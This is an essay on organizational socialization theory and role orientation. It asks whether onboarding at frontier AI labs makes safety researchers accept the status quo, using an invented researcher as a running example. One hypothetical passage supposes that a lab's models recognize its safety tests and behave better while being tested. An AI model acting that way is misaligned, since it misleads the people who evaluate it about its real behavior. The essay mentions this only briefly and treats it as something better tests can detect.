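# How organizations bring in newcomers, and whether onboarding at AI labs makes safety researchers accept the status quo

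## What newcomers learn when they join an organization

Organizational socialization is the process by which a newcomer learns the skills, norms and expectations needed to act as a member of an organization. Its best-known theory comes from two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, John Van Maanen and Edgar Schein, in *Toward a theory of organizational socialization* (1977), who described six dimensions on which onboarding varies and tied them to how newcomers later treat their jobs. In the version they published in 1979 they defined socialization as acquiring "the social knowledge and skills necessary to assume an organizational role", and researchers still quote that wording, for instance in *How long are newcomers new in different occupations?*

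Managers usually call the organized part of socialization onboarding, but much of socialization happens without a plan. According to Epstein (1983), in *Socialization practices and their consequences*, newcomers learn which behaviors, attitudes, work styles, norms and career paths are considered acceptable. They learn much of this from what the people around them say and do, whether or not anyone meant to teach it.

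Basic assumptions are the hardest part of an organization's culture to teach deliberately. *Organizational Culture* (Schein, 1990) describes them as ways of perceiving, thinking and feeling that a group learned because they once solved its problems, and that its members no longer question. Schein gives two companies as examples. At the "Action Company", a fast-growing technology manufacturer, people shout each other down in meetings because they believe an idea is true only if it survives an argument, and they expect employees to disobey the boss when that is the right thing to do. At the "Multi Company", a century-old chemical firm, people believe that truth comes from senior scientists, and they treat their jobs as private territory. Schein noticed that when a consultant there left memos with one department to pass on to others, the memos almost never arrived. He concluded that employees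 saw giving a colleague unrequested information as an intrusion. Firms don't put rules like these in handbooks, so an engineer who moved from one company to the other would have to work them out from other people's reactions.

Some of this learning happens before the first day. Schein points out that an organization tends to recruit people who already hold the "right" assumptions, which leaves it less socializing to do. Epstein found a case of this in the main engineering group of a computer firm, where supervisors looked for individualistic, creative recruits and ended up with a rather homogeneous group. This complicates any claim about what onboarding does, because a newcomer who agrees with the company after a year may have already agreed with it at the interview.

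### Roles and role orientation

A role is the set of expectations about what the holder of a position does, how they do it and for what purpose. Most jobs leave the holder some room to change the role.

People approach the same role differently. Suppose two accountants each inherit the same monthly report from the same predecessor. One keeps producing it, while the other asks who reads it, finds that nobody does, and proposes something else. Researchers call a person's approach to a role their role orientation, which ranges from custodial (taking the role as given) to innovative (redefining it). For half a century, they have been interested in the claim that a person's role orientation depends partly on how the organization brought them in, and not only on temperament.

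### Why the first months carry so much weight

*Organizational Entry* (Louis, 1979), a working paper on how newcomers experience joining a firm, separates change, contrast and surprise. Change is a public difference, such as a new city, title or salary, that anyone could list in advance. Contrast is what stands out to a particular person against the places they knew before, so two graduates who enter the same bank will notice different things. Surprise is the gap between what someone anticipated and what they experience, including what they learn about themselves. One of Louis's examples is a recruit who took a job for its freedom and found they didn't want so much of it.

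Newcomers are badly placed to explain the surprises they meet in a new job. If an expected raise does not come, an employee of some years can probably tell whether the whole company has cut its budget or their own work has been judged poor, and can check that reading with a colleague. A newcomer has no such experience to draw on and no colleague to ask. Louis expects newcomers to rely instead on interpretations they learned elsewhere, often without noticing. They may take a manager's passing bad mood for a permanent trait, or blame themselves for something that has nothing to do with them. By Louis's account, learning how the organization works typically takes the first six to ten months. During that time newcomers also tend to be at the edge of the informal networks through which information and influence travel. They are likely to notice things that longer-serving colleagues no longer see,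 but they have little standing to raise them.

Louis proposed a framework but did not test it. The larger research tradition reached a similar picture through uncertainty reduction theory, which holds that people find uncertainty uncomfortable and act to reduce it. In *New Horizons for Newcomer Organizational Socialization*, Bauer, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) apply the theory to newcomers, who are unsure about their tasks, their colleagues, the organization and what others expect. This uncertainty produces anxiety, which leads newcomers to seek information. Organizations can ease it by providing structure and clear instruction.

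According to Schein, people also hold on to these answers because shared assumptions reduce their anxiety by making events understandable and predictable. He compares some aspects of culture to a psychological defense mechanism. If he is right, a newcomer who adopts the organization's view gets relief as well as information, and would lose some of that relief by giving the view up later.

Insiders supply the local view. Bauer and colleagues reviewed 256 studies of newcomers and statistically combined the results of 183 of them. Newcomers who received more mentoring and support from insiders tended to be more socially accepted, understand their role more clearly, master their tasks better and feel that they fit in. The correlations ranged from .22 to .38, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Undermining by insiders had even larger correlations in the opposite direction,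 from −.39 to −.50, though fewer studies had examined it. These correlations don't establish cause, since people who fit in easily may also attract more help. They also concern how well newcomers settle in, not whether they come to agree with what they find.

In *Reclaiming the Social in Socialization*, newcomers who heard more interpretation from insiders had more chances to test their half-formed understanding, and they ended up replicating the organization's existing practices. Those with little access to such interpretation relied on previous experience and decided for themselves how to do things. Some newcomers could also draw on long experience elsewhere. So the same conversations that keep a newcomer from misreading a refused raise also seem to pass on the existing way of working.

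Epstein proposes that innovation needs a moderate amount of anxiety. Newcomers with no anxiety have no reason to depart from established ways of working, while very anxious newcomers cling to them for safety. She draws on earlier research that found a "creative tension" among scientists and engineers who had some uncertainty but also a fairly high level of security. The proposal is hard to test because what counts as moderate differs from person to person. Her own evidence came from interviews with 13 supervisors at the computer firm, so it reflects the views of the people doing the socializing. Still, one result is suggestive. The firm's engineers had no fixed timetable for promotion, which according to the theory should have made them anxious and cautious, but Epstein concluded that it need not have that effect in a fast-growing, high-technology company.

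### Rebellion, creative individualism and conformity

Schein sorts the results of socialization by how much of the organization's culture a newcomer accepts: all of it (conformity), none of it (rebellion), or the pivotal assumptions but not the peripheral ones (creative individualism). He expects rebels who cannot leave to turn to subversion and sabotage. Accepting only the pivotal assumptions leaves creative individualists free to be inventive about the organization's tasks and how it performs them.

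Much then depends on what counts as pivotal. Epstein, who applies the distinction to norms and values, describes the pivotal ones as "absolutely necessary to the organization". Some cases are easy. A hospital can tolerate a surgeon who ignores the dress code, but not one who ignores sterile procedure. However, newcomers aren't given a list, and *Individual in Organization or Society* points out that they often have trouble telling which norms are peripheral. Leaders and staff may also disagree about which ones are.

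If a company's leaders treat "we must build this, and soon" as a pivotal belief, a creative individualist in Schein's sense accepts it and innovates elsewhere, so even this independent-sounding employee may never question the company's direction. A dissenter who accepts the dress code, the meetings and the software, and rejects only that belief, fits none of Schein's three outcomes.

Epstein places the scheme's outcomes on a line from innovative to non-innovative. She puts rebellion at the non-innovative end with conformity, because a rebel is too busy fighting the system to create anything. That is reasonable if the aim is better computers, but it would be an odd way to score someone whose employer hoped to hear objections.

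### A safety researcher with three ways in

Some AI companies say they want such objections from part of their staff. A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. A safety hire is someone a frontier lab recruits to study or reduce the risks from those models.

Ruth, an invented newcomer to an AI lab, has spent four years at a university studying whether language models behave differently when they can tell that someone is testing them. She thinks the labs release models faster than anyone can examine them, and she says so at her interview. The lab likes her work and could bring her in through one of three arrangements. She could join a cohort of a dozen fellows who all start on the same day and stay for a fixed number of months. She could join a separate safety group, whose members all do work like hers.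 Or she could be the only safety researcher on a team that trains models, and learn the job from the engineers who sit near her.

In her second month Ruth reports a worrying test result, and the release date doesn't change. This is a surprise in Louis's sense, and she can't yet interpret it. Perhaps managers weighed the result and had good reasons to go ahead, or perhaps nobody read it. The other fellows would know no more than she does. An engineer on the training team might tell her that the tests always flag something, while a colleague in the safety group might say this is the third time this year that a worrying result hasn't delayed a release.

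Whether Ruth keeps her objections may depend on her mentor and the people she joins with, as well as on her team. Schein's account gives some support to the idea that the training team would wear her objections down and the safety group would preserve them. He says units within one organization can have independent or conflicting cultures, so a newcomer could dissent from the wider organization by conforming to her unit. But he also expects individual apprenticeship to push a newcomer in whatever direction the mentor leans, and he thinks people who enter as a group may become loyal together or rebellious together. An engineer with doubts about the release could be better at teaching Ruth to object than a safety group that had given up objecting.

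Nobody appears to have published a measurement of role orientation among safety hires. Of the studies that Bauer and colleagues reviewed, 12% covered workers in engineering, information technology or high technology, which is the nearest of their categories to Ruth's job. Any argument about her has to combine evidence of different kinds, and it goes wrong easily unless three questions stay apart:

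- How do frontier labs onboard safety hires? This is a matter of record: who arrives in a group, who teaches them, for how long and in which team. Job advertisements, program descriptions and the accounts of staff can answer at least part of it.
- What does that onboarding do to a safety hire's role orientation? Here the evidence has to come from other occupations, and someone has to judge how far business graduates or computer engineers resemble Ruth. Selection gets in the way as well, because the lab chose her and she chose the lab.
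- Does role orientation govern challenge to strategy, that is, questioning what the organization is trying to do or how fast, as distinct from changing how one's own job is done?

The last of these is the easiest to overlook. A questionnaire about how Ruth does her job would score her as an innovator if she replaced the lab's tests with far better ones of her own, even if she never again mentioned the release schedule. It would score her as a conformist if she ran the tests exactly as her predecessor left them, even if she wrote to the chief executive every month to say that the company should slow down.

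## Accepting a role, changing its methods and changing its purpose

A person can change how a job gets done without changing what it is for, so calling Ruth an innovator or a conformist is too coarse. Van Maanen and Schein therefore distinguish three orientations. A newcomer with a custodial orientation accepts the role's purpose and methods as the last holder left them. In content innovation, the newcomer keeps the purpose but changes the knowledge or methods used to achieve it. In role innovation, the newcomer changes the purpose.

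A doctor who joins a small-town clinic could approach the job in three ways. A custodial doctor treats the patients who come in, much as the previous doctor did. A content innovator treats the same patients but stops using a drug the clinic has prescribed for years, because another did better in newer trials. A role innovator decides that the job is to keep the whole town healthy, including people who don't come to the clinic, and starts spending two days a week on the water supply.

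Custodial doctors needn't be lazy or timid. Schein's *Occupational Socialization in the Professions* (1970), published seven years before the theory appeared, described a career that looks much like the custodial one. The practitioner accepts the profession's current norms, knowledge and licensing procedures, and is content with a traditionally defined role. But he also "works hard at maintaining present professional norms" and favors strong professional associations. Such a person could cause an employer considerable trouble. An engineer who won't sign off a bridge because the profession's rules forbid it is defying the construction firm by being custodial toward engineering, so it matters whose version of the role someone accepts.

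Later researchers often use "role innovation" more loosely than Van Maanen and Schein did. In *Role innovation in the world of work* (1987), a study of about 1,700 British managers who changed jobs, the term means introducing significant new behaviors into a role. Both the doctor with the new drug and the doctor at the waterworks would probably count as innovators under that definition. *Newcomer Innovative Role Orientation* (2019), a conference paper on recent graduates, likewise puts changes to procedures and changes to a role's aims on a single continuum. When such a study finds that some newcomers innovated, readers can't tell whether any of them questioned the job's purpose.

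### Nicholson's four modes

Nigel Nicholson, a British organizational psychologist, published a theory of work role transitions in 1984. He asked how far people change when they start a new job and how far they change the job itself. Combining the two kinds of change gives four modes of adjustment.

| Mode | Change in the person | Change in the role | Where Nicholson expects it |
|---|---|---|---|
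| Replication | Little | Little | Low discretion, low novelty |
| Absorption | Much | Little | Low discretion, high novelty |
| Determination | Little | Much | High discretion, low novelty |
| Exploration | Much | Much | High discretion, high novelty |

In replication, a nurse moves to a near-identical ward across town and carries on as before. In absorption, she moves to intensive care and learns its equipment and protocols without changing them. In determination, she might persuade a new ward to adopt her old hospital's way of handing over patients between shifts. In exploration, she might set up a hospital's first home-care service, and have to learn a new kind of work while deciding what it should consist of.

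Discretion is how much freedom a job gives people to decide what to do and how. People with very little discretion can adapt to the job or carry on as they are, but they can't change the job much. Novelty is how much the job requires people to do things they haven't done before, and a job that requires nothing new gives them little reason to change. Nicholson also expects people with a strong desire for control to reshape the role, and people with a strong desire for feedback to change themselves, since they keep finding out what others think of their work. He thinks the outcome also depends on the habits people bring from earlier jobs and how the new employer inducts them.

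Nicholson agrees with Van Maanen and Schein that fitting in is only one way to adjust. In both replication and absorption, the newcomer leaves the role unchanged, so Van Maanen and Schein would call either one custodial. They do not record whether a custodial newcomer has changed as a person. Nicholson's "change in the role" includes both new methods and new purposes, which Van Maanen and Schein treat separately.

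That omission matters for Ruth. If she runs the lab's tests exactly as she found them, eight months on the training team may have persuaded her that they are good enough, or she may still believe everything she believed at her interview. Her colleagues couldn't tell which from her work, but she has stopped being a critic only if she was persuaded.

The theories also differ about what leads newcomers to accept or change their roles. Van Maanen and Schein focus mainly on onboarding. Thomas (1999), in *Organisational Socialisation*, places their framework in a "people processing era" of research, which concentrated on how organizations shape essentially passive newcomers. Nicholson gives much more weight to the job and to the person's motives. If he is right, a lab that wanted Ruth to keep questioning things could redesign her first months with little effect, unless it also gave her some discretion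 in her job.

### How the predictions have fared

Direct tests of Nicholson's predictions have had mixed results. *Mismatches in work role transitions* (West and Rushton, 1989) used questionnaires and diaries to study 145 student nurses at various stages of training. Student nurses have very little discretion, which discourages them from changing their role, while a strong desire for control encourages it. Those with a high desire for control were more likely to innovate in their role, though presumably only in the loose sense, since few of them probably redefined the purpose of nursing. Several of Nicholson's other predictions held too. But because all the nurses worked in the same low-discretion environment, the comparison is evidence about their motives and can't show what more discretion would have done.

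The theory did worse in a test on new hires in ordinary jobs. Job discretion and job novelty had little effect on how much newcomers changed the job or themselves. Their needs for control and feedback had significant effects on how much they changed themselves, but not on how much they changed the job. Nicholson had expected this result for feedback, but he had expected the need for control to lead newcomers to change the job, as it did among the student nurses.

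Parts of the onboarding did have significant effects on the new hires. How much they changed themselves depended on whether the organization had affirmed or stripped away the identity they arrived with, and how much they changed the job depended on whether they had a fixed timetable for moving to the next stage. These results favor Van Maanen and Schein's emphasis on onboarding over Nicholson's emphasis on the job, but they come from only one sample and may not generalize well to nurses or safety researchers.

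Sometimes there is no existing role to accept or change. West, Nicholson and Rees (1987), in *Transitions into newly created jobs*, studied 2,304 British managers, 1,100 of whom they followed over time, and found that between 34 and 50 percent of job moves were into newly created jobs. Someone in a new job has no predecessor to copy, but can still be custodial by accepting what a manager had in mind when creating it. If Ruth is the first safety researcher on her training team, the engineers may have a firmer idea of her job than she does, and she could adopt it without feeling that she had conformed.

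### Commitment, performance and speaking up

Much of the research on newcomers measures job satisfaction, commitment to the organization or intention to quit. Thomas treats these as secondary outcomes, which give no information about the process of socialization. They don't reveal role orientation either. A committed employee may defend the organization's methods or may find its mistakes hard to tolerate.

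Ashforth and Saks, in *Socialization tactics* (1996), surveyed business school graduates four and ten months into new jobs. Graduates with more structured onboarding reported less role innovation and more commitment. Structure could have affected the two separately, so this result doesn't show that commitment suppresses innovation. Graduates with less structured onboarding, though less committed, rated their own performance higher. They may have been better at their jobs, or they may have been judging themselves by standards they had chosen.

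Ashforth and Saks also separated attempted role innovation from actual role innovation, which is useful for describing someone as junior as Ruth. If her manager turns down every change she proposes, her role stays the same even though she hasn't accepted it.

Speaking up at work with suggestions, concerns or objections is usually called employee voice. Voice and innovation can occur separately. The small-town doctor could switch drugs without telling anyone, while a colleague who accepts the role as it is could complain about parking in staff meetings. People often challenge strategy by speaking up, but they can also do so through their actions, for instance by resigning in protest.

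Role innovation comes closest to challenging strategy, because both concern purpose. Role innovation concerns the purpose of a job, and a challenge to strategy concerns the purpose of the organization. These purposes are nearly the same for a chief executive but usually very different for a new researcher. However, a researcher who claimed a right to veto releases would be changing both her role and how the company decides its pace.

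### Four hard cases

Suppose Ruth finds that the lab's models recognize its safety tests and behave better during them. She builds a replacement test from records of ordinary use, which the models can't tell from real use. She never mentions the release date or challenges the lab's strategy. This is a good example of content innovation, because she changes her methods while the purpose of her job is still to report risks before release.

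Her test might still affect the strategy. It could expose a fault so serious that managers postpone the release, which they might not have done if Ruth had only argued for a delay. It could also take two days instead of the old test's two weeks, and let the lab release sooner. Neither result would be much evidence of whether Ruth is willing to object, so the number of delayed releases would be a bad measure of dissent.

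A refusal to run a test is harder to classify, because the classification depends on Ruth's reasons. She may think the test is worthless and want to replace it, in which case she is partway to content innovation. She may think that managers have already settled the date and want a test result only for show, in which case she is disputing the purpose of her role and perhaps the company's strategy as well. Or she may object that the test requires her to coax dangerous instructions out of a model, which she believes no responsible researcher should do. She would then be custodial toward her profession, like the engineer with the bridge, even while disobeying her employer.

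If Ruth refuses to run the test and a colleague runs it that afternoon, she has at most tried to change the role, which is still the same. If she refuses by quietly leaving the test off her list, she hasn't voiced an objection either.

Now suppose that Ruth follows every procedure and argues openly, in meetings and in writing, that the company should pause. Her role orientation is custodial, yet she is challenging the strategy about as directly as an employee can. Following the procedures may help her, because nobody can accuse her of skewing the tests to support her argument. In Nicholson's terms she might well be in absorption, because she has learned a lot of engineering since she arrived, but that kind of personal change can leave a person's convictions unchanged.

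Newcomers can therefore innovate in their roles without challenging the company's strategy, or do the reverse. A finding that some kind of onboarding reduces role innovation doesn't show how it affects dissent about the company's direction.

The two can even conflict when a lab hires someone to dissent. In one hypothetical post, the holder writes the strongest possible case against each planned release. The previous holder did this every time, and managers read each case but released the model anyway. A newcomer who continues in the same way is dissenting but is also fully custodial. Content innovation might mean interviewing the engineers before writing the case. Role innovation might mean deciding that the job is to help releases go smoothly, and no longer raising objections. A lab that measured only role innovation would count that change as a success.

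Innovation can also be something a supervisor expects of a newcomer. *Newcomer Innovative Role Orientation* uses two rounds of data from 102 graduates of a university in south China. Supervisors' expectations of creativity predicted an innovative orientation indirectly, through the newcomers' engagement with their work. The link was stronger among those who did not see themselves as insiders. The paper's explanation is that insiders have more standing to lose by proposing changes, which colleagues don't always welcome. Similarly, engineers at Epstein's computer firm, which recruited individualistic and creative people, could fit in by being inventive.

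How far a hired dissenter challenges the company's strategy depends on the brief. A memo against releasing a model in March does challenge strategy, because it concerns how fast the company moves. But if the brief covers only the timing of releases, a dissenter who keeps to it will never ask whether the company should build such models at all. A dissenter who asked that would no longer be custodial, meaning someone who accepts the role as given.

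## The six dimensions of onboarding and what Van Maanen and Schein predicted

Socialization tactics are the ways an organization structures a newcomer's early experience: whom they learn with, where, in what order, on what schedule, from whom, and whether colleagues accept them as they are or try to change them. Van Maanen and Schein grouped these tactics into six pairs of opposites. For most pairs, they predicted that one tactic would lead newcomers to accept a role as they found it and the other would lead them to change it. Managers sometimes choose the tactics deliberately, but often they repeat what they did with the last recruit. The theory covers promotions and transfers as well as first jobs, so a nurse who becomes a ward manager counts as a newcomer again.

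Many of the examples come from police work. Van Maanen had gone through a police academy as a recruit and then accompanied patrol officers on the job. *Police Socialization* followed the job attitudes of new officers in a large city department and found that socialization there was fast and powerful. The officers ended up with an outlook he summarized as "lay low, don't make waves". He was also writing about business at the time, including a 1976 article titled "Rookie cops and rookie managers" (MIT Sloan, 2022).

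### In a class or alone

In collective socialization, a group of recruits goes through the same experiences together, as in army basic training. In individual socialization, newcomers learn one at a time, as apprentices do.

Recruits who start together face the same problems and talk about them constantly, so they soon agree on what is going on and how to deal with it. A recruit who wants to do something different then has to break with friends as well as instructors. Van Maanen and Schein therefore expected collective socialization to produce mostly custodial newcomers. But Epstein points out that recruits who spend their time apart from existing members may develop their own solidarity, which makes them harder to win over.

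Formal and informal socialization differ in where the learning happens. Under a formal tactic, the organization separates newcomers from regular members and puts them through a program designed for them, as a police academy does. Under an informal tactic, newcomers learn on the job by trial and error, among people who have their own work to do.

Epstein says formal training prepares a newcomer for a status, while informal training prepares them for a role. A police recruit might learn at the academy how an officer should dress, salute and speak to the public, and then learn in a patrol car what to do about a drunk who won't get off a bus. Formal programs focus on attitudes and give clear instructions about what newcomers may and may not do, so Van Maanen and Schein expected them to produce custodial responses too.

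Onboarding rarely ends with the formal program, though. New police officers go from the academy to a patrol car, where a veteran may tell them to forget most of what their instructors taught. A researcher who studied only the academy would then badly misunderstand the officers' onboarding.

Collective training is usually formal and individual training usually informal, but not always. One recruit can take a formal course alone, and 20 interns can start on the same morning and get no training.

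### Where the result depends on the teachers

Van Maanen and Schein thought that individual and informal onboarding could each produce either conformity or innovation, depending on the outlook of the people teaching the newcomers. Later researchers mostly dropped this qualification and counted both tactics as sources of innovation, beginning with Jones's 1986 study of business graduates.

The reason for the qualification is that an apprentice has no fellow recruits to compare notes with, so one teacher's view of the job carries great weight. Informal onboarding works similarly, because newcomers learn from whoever happens to be around rather than from an official program. Van Maanen and Schein wrote that it has the "potential for more extreme responses" than formal training does. On this view, a cautious colleague could make a newcomer more custodial than any formal program would.

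The computer firm Epstein studied shows what these tactics look like when the teachers favor innovation. Twelve of the 13 supervisors described an unstructured place where newcomers were on their own, and one compared it to "a sink or swim situation". Ten said that people picked up how the firm worked "by osmosis". Some new engineers had an official mentor for technical help and general questions, but the supervisors guided newcomers individually rather than in classes. Epstein expected this arrangement to produce innovative engineers because the supervisors were inventive themselves. If the supervisors had disliked change, the same arrangement should have produced engineers who disliked it too.

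Epstein adds that if the teachers are all alike, newcomers who learn from them one at a time will turn out alike too. A company can therefore end up with a uniform staff without training recruits as a group. Each newcomer may even feel they reached the common opinion independently, since they weren't taught it together.

Suppose Ruth joins the lab's training team and learns the job from the engineers near her. Her onboarding is individual and informal, but that alone gives no reason to expect her to conform or to innovate. We would first have to know what the engineers are like, for example whether they argue about every worrying test result or treat the tests as paperwork.

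### Steps and timetables

The next two pairs are easy to confuse. One is about whether newcomers know which steps lead to the job they want, and the other is about whether they know how long each step will take.

In sequential socialization, newcomers go through a known series of steps. A future surgeon, for example, goes through medical school, then an internship, then a residency. In random socialization, the steps are unknown, unclear or constantly changing. There is no standard route to becoming a general manager, for example. One may have come up through sales, another through the factory, and a third through a foreign subsidiary.

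Van Maanen and Schein expected sequential socialization to produce custodial responses. Each step builds on the one before, and people who have already passed a step can explain what it takes, so a trainee who wants to finish has good reason to do as they did. Someone on a random route may meet several groups with different ideas about the job, and can't get ahead by following a predecessor's route. Epstein suggests that random socialization may also encourage innovation because people who aren't worrying about the next step can concentrate on their work.

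In fixed socialization, the newcomer knows the timetable. Many universities, for example, tell new professors what year their tenure will be decided. In variable socialization, the newcomer doesn't know when the next step will come, as when a manager promises a promotion "when you're ready".

Van Maanen and Schein predicted that a fixed timetable would lead to innovation and a variable one to custodial responses. They argued that people who don't know when they will move up become anxious and look for clues in rumors and in what happened to others. Whoever decides on promotions becomes very powerful, and the safest way to deal with that person is to give no offense. Trainees who know when the next stage begins have less to fear from asking an awkward question.

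This is perhaps the shakiest of the predictions. A timetable also puts pressure on people, because colleagues tend to see anyone who falls behind it as a failure. A professor with a tenure decision in six years may well avoid a project that would take eight. The prediction also fits badly with Epstein's proposal about moderate anxiety. She says a fixed timetable leaves newcomers with little anxiety, which on her account should make them conform. Jones later classed fixed timetables as encouraging conformity.

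### Tournaments and contests

Van Maanen described a seventh pair in *People processing*, a 1978 article he wrote alone. In tournament socialization, an organization sorts people early into tracks according to their supposed ability, and those who lose a round can't get back in. In some school systems, for example, a child's placement at 11 largely determines whether they can go to university. In contest socialization, people start each round with the same chances, regardless of how they did in the last one.

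The tournament should discourage innovation, because one failure can end a career and the known way of doing things is the least likely to fail. In a contest, people can take a risk and lose without ending their careers. Epstein expects contests to also encourage cooperation and more tolerance of individual differences.

The 1979 chapter has only the other six pairs, and most later research has followed it. The omission could matter in a company with fast promotion. Two firms might train their recruits the same way, but if a bad first year permanently hurts a recruit's prospects at one of them, recruits there have much more reason to be careful.

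### Predecessors

In serial socialization, a newcomer learns a role from people experienced in the same kind of role. A new patrol officer usually has a veteran as a first partner, and Van Maanen and Schein thought this helped explain why patrol work changed so little from one generation of officers to the next. In disjunctive socialization, no such person is available. The first woman to become a manager in an all-male firm has no colleague who can show her how a woman does the job there, and someone in a newly created post has no predecessor to learn from.

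Serial socialization makes life predictable because newcomers can see in their predecessors what they will be doing in five years. They have little reason to invent an alternative. Van Maanen and Schein predicted a custodial response. Epstein notes that the organization may stagnate as a result, and that anyone who differs from the usual holder of the role looks deviant.

Newcomers with nobody to copy have to work out the role for themselves. Van Maanen and Schein expected these newcomers to be more innovative, though they may also be confused. Epstein describes them as learning "by ordeal", finding out what works through exposure to the job. An organization might leave newcomers without anyone to copy on purpose, to get rid of its old ways, or by accident, for instance when a whole department resigns before its replacements start.

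Whether onboarding is serial or disjunctive depends on whether the people teaching the newcomer have the same kind of role, not on how much they teach. If Ruth joins the separate safety group, her onboarding is serial, because the people teaching her do work like hers. If she is the only safety researcher on the training team, it is disjunctive even if an engineer spends two hours a day helping her, because the engineer has a different kind of role.

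According to the theory, the lack of a predecessor should help Ruth, on the training team, invent her own version of the job, but engineers with settled views could pull her toward theirs. Van Maanen and Schein did not weight the six pairs, so their theory cannot be used to calculate which influence would be stronger.

### Identity

The last pair, investiture and divestiture, concerns whether onboarding serves to "confirm or disconfirm the entering identity" of the newcomer. Investiture confirms it. A firm that recruits a well-known executive may pay for the move, arrange a dinner with the president and make clear that it wants the executive to stay the same. Divestiture strips the old identity away. Marine recruits lose their hair, their clothes and contact with their friends, and endure harassment and unpleasant chores until they have earned a new identity. Monasteries and military academies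 have used milder or harsher versions of this.

Investiture lets newcomers keep their identity and the ideas that came with it. Epstein describes it as a kind of honeymoon, in which colleagues make no unreasonable demands, put up with oddities and listen to new suggestions. Van Maanen and Schein therefore expected investiture to produce innovative responses. They expected divestiture to produce custodial responses, because it makes recruits more alike and binds them closely to one another, and because the disruption makes them anxious.

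Investiture preserves the traits recruits already have, so those who arrive with great respect for established practice may keep it. A firm that selects such people and then affirms them shouldn't expect much innovation. Jones also reversed Van Maanen and Schein's prediction about investiture, grouping it with conformity.

Epstein sees this pair as an overview of the others, because accepting or changing someone's identity reinforces the rest of their onboarding. That may be right, but it makes the pair hard to study separately. If marines turn out to be custodial, the cause could be the shaved heads, the platoon, the drill or the veteran sergeants.

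### Which combinations lead where

Van Maanen and Schein end the chapter with three propositions about combinations of tactics, one for each role orientation. The table compares these with what they expected from each tactic alone. A dash means that the proposition leaves out that pair of tactics.

| Pair | Each tactic alone | Custodial combination | Content innovation combination | Role innovation combination |
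|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective or individual | Collective: custodial. Individual: depends on the teachers | – | Collective | Individual |
| Formal or informal | Formal: custodial. Informal: depends on the teachers | – | Formal | Informal |
| Sequential or random | Sequential: custodial. Random: innovative | Sequential | Random | Random |
| Fixed or variable | Fixed: innovative. Variable: custodial | Variable | Fixed | – |
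| Serial or disjunctive | Serial: custodial. Disjunctive: innovative | Serial | Disjunctive | Disjunctive |
| Investiture or divestiture | Investiture: innovative. Divestiture: custodial | Divestiture | – | Investiture |

An old craft guild is an example of the custodial combination. Recruits know the steps to joining, but not when the masters will let them take the next one. The masters are also their only model of success, and they make recruits give up their former habits. With so much to lose and such a clear example to follow, most recruits will probably do what the masters do.

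Role innovation calls for nearly the opposite. The newcomer arrives alone and learns informally, with no predecessor or set path, and the employer likes them as they are. The doctor who decided to look after the whole town and its water supply might have started this way, if the clinic was new and the town was just glad to have found a doctor.

Individual and informal onboarding are part of this combination even though neither leads to innovation by itself. Van Maanen and Schein probably included them because they give newcomers more freedom. Training recruits as a group or through an official program limits how far anyone can depart from the common view, and redefining a role's purpose is a very large departure. But the same freedom can produce an extreme conformist if the teachers favor conformity. By this argument, a company can't expect originality just from hiring people one at a time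 and giving them no training.

The combination for content innovation is the strangest of the three because it includes collective and formal onboarding, each of which should make newcomers custodial on its own. One explanation may be that instructors in a formal program, who work apart from the daily business, can teach methods that the business hasn't adopted yet, and the class can come to regard those methods as normal. For example, a group of young doctors might all learn to prescribe the better drug at medical school. If they then go to clinics where no older doctor talks them out of it, they will practice medicine differently from their predecessors without doubting that the job is to treat patients.

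Formal group training can therefore make people custodial about purpose and innovative about methods. The young doctors are hard to place on Epstein's single scale from innovative to non-innovative, because their class has made them uniform but also changed how they work.

Ruth's cohort of fellows would have at least two of the five features that Van Maanen and Schein linked to content innovation, since the fellows start together and stay for a fixed number of months. If the lab also taught them formally, gave them no predecessors to copy and set no sequence of steps, the theory would predict that they would produce better safety tests, but not that they would question what the tests are for.

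### What the predictions rested on

Van Maanen and Schein called their work a set of "interrelated theoretical propositions". They reasoned from Van Maanen's fieldwork and other people's studies of settings such as hospitals, prisons and the army. They did not measure the six pairs in a sample of organizations or test statistically whether any pair was associated with a particular role orientation.

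Fieldwork was a sensible place to start, because an observer in a patrol car can hear a veteran contradict the academy and watch a rookie decide whom to believe, which a questionnaire might easily miss. But real organizations use many tactics at once, which makes their effects hard to separate. Police onboarding is collective and formal at the academy and serial afterwards, and it strips away much of a recruit's civilian identity. It could produce cautious officers even if only one of these features had any effect. Police departments also attract particular kinds of people, and patrol work might make anyone cautious after a year.

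Epstein's 1983 study was an early attempt to test the predictions on a new case. She reasoned that an innovative organization should use the tactics that lead to innovation, which she took to be the informal, individual, fixed, contest, random, disjunctive and investiture ones. The supervisors' descriptions matched all of these except the fixed tactic, because there was no timetable.

Six out of seven is weaker support than it sounds, because the study had no second firm for comparison and didn't measure whether any of the new engineers were innovative. Epstein relied on an internal company document and an outside researcher's assessment to judge that the firm as a whole was innovative. Her results would look the same if the firm had hired inventive engineers and left them alone.

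## Jones's 1986 study of business graduates

Gareth Jones, a management researcher, tested the predictions on 102 people who had just finished an MBA and were starting company jobs. His article, "Socialization Tactics, Self-Efficacy, and Newcomers' Adjustments to Organizations", appeared in the *Academy of Management Journal* in 1986. Graduates who described structured onboarding tended to report accepting their jobs as they found them, while those who described unstructured onboarding tended to report changing them.

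Later researchers also used his questionnaire. QIC-WD's *Organizational Socialization*, a guide from an American center that studies the child welfare workforce, calls it the most common way to assess socialization tactics. Much of what researchers know about onboarding and role orientation therefore depends on the questions Jones chose.

### Six pairs on one scale

Jones sorted Van Maanen and Schein's six pairs of tactics into three groups. Context tactics concern the setting in which newcomers get information, content tactics concern what they learn about the steps ahead, and social tactics concern how experienced colleagues treat them.

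| Group | Institutionalized | Individualized |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Collective, formal | Individual, informal |
| Content | Sequential, fixed | Random, variable |
| Social | Serial, investiture | Disjunctive, divestiture |

He then combined all six pairs into a single scale, running from institutionalized socialization, which is structured, to individualized socialization, in which newcomers mostly have to find their own way.

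A single scale gives each newcomer one number that is easy to compare, but it fits some well-known kinds of onboarding badly. Marine training is collective and formal, which should put it near the institutionalized end, but it also strips recruits of their old identity, which Jones counted as individualized. A bank that put its trainees through an equally strict program but treated them kindly would score as more institutionalized than the Marines.

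Jones's scale also doesn't distinguish the combination of tactics that Van Maanen and Schein linked to content innovation, because that combination includes tactics from both ends. A newcomer who went through it would score near the middle, like someone whose onboarding was moderately structured in every respect.

### Why Jones reversed two predictions

To combine the pairs of tactics into one scale, Jones had to decide which tactic in each pair to associate with conformity. He associated fixed timetables and investiture with conformity, the opposite of what Van Maanen and Schein had predicted.

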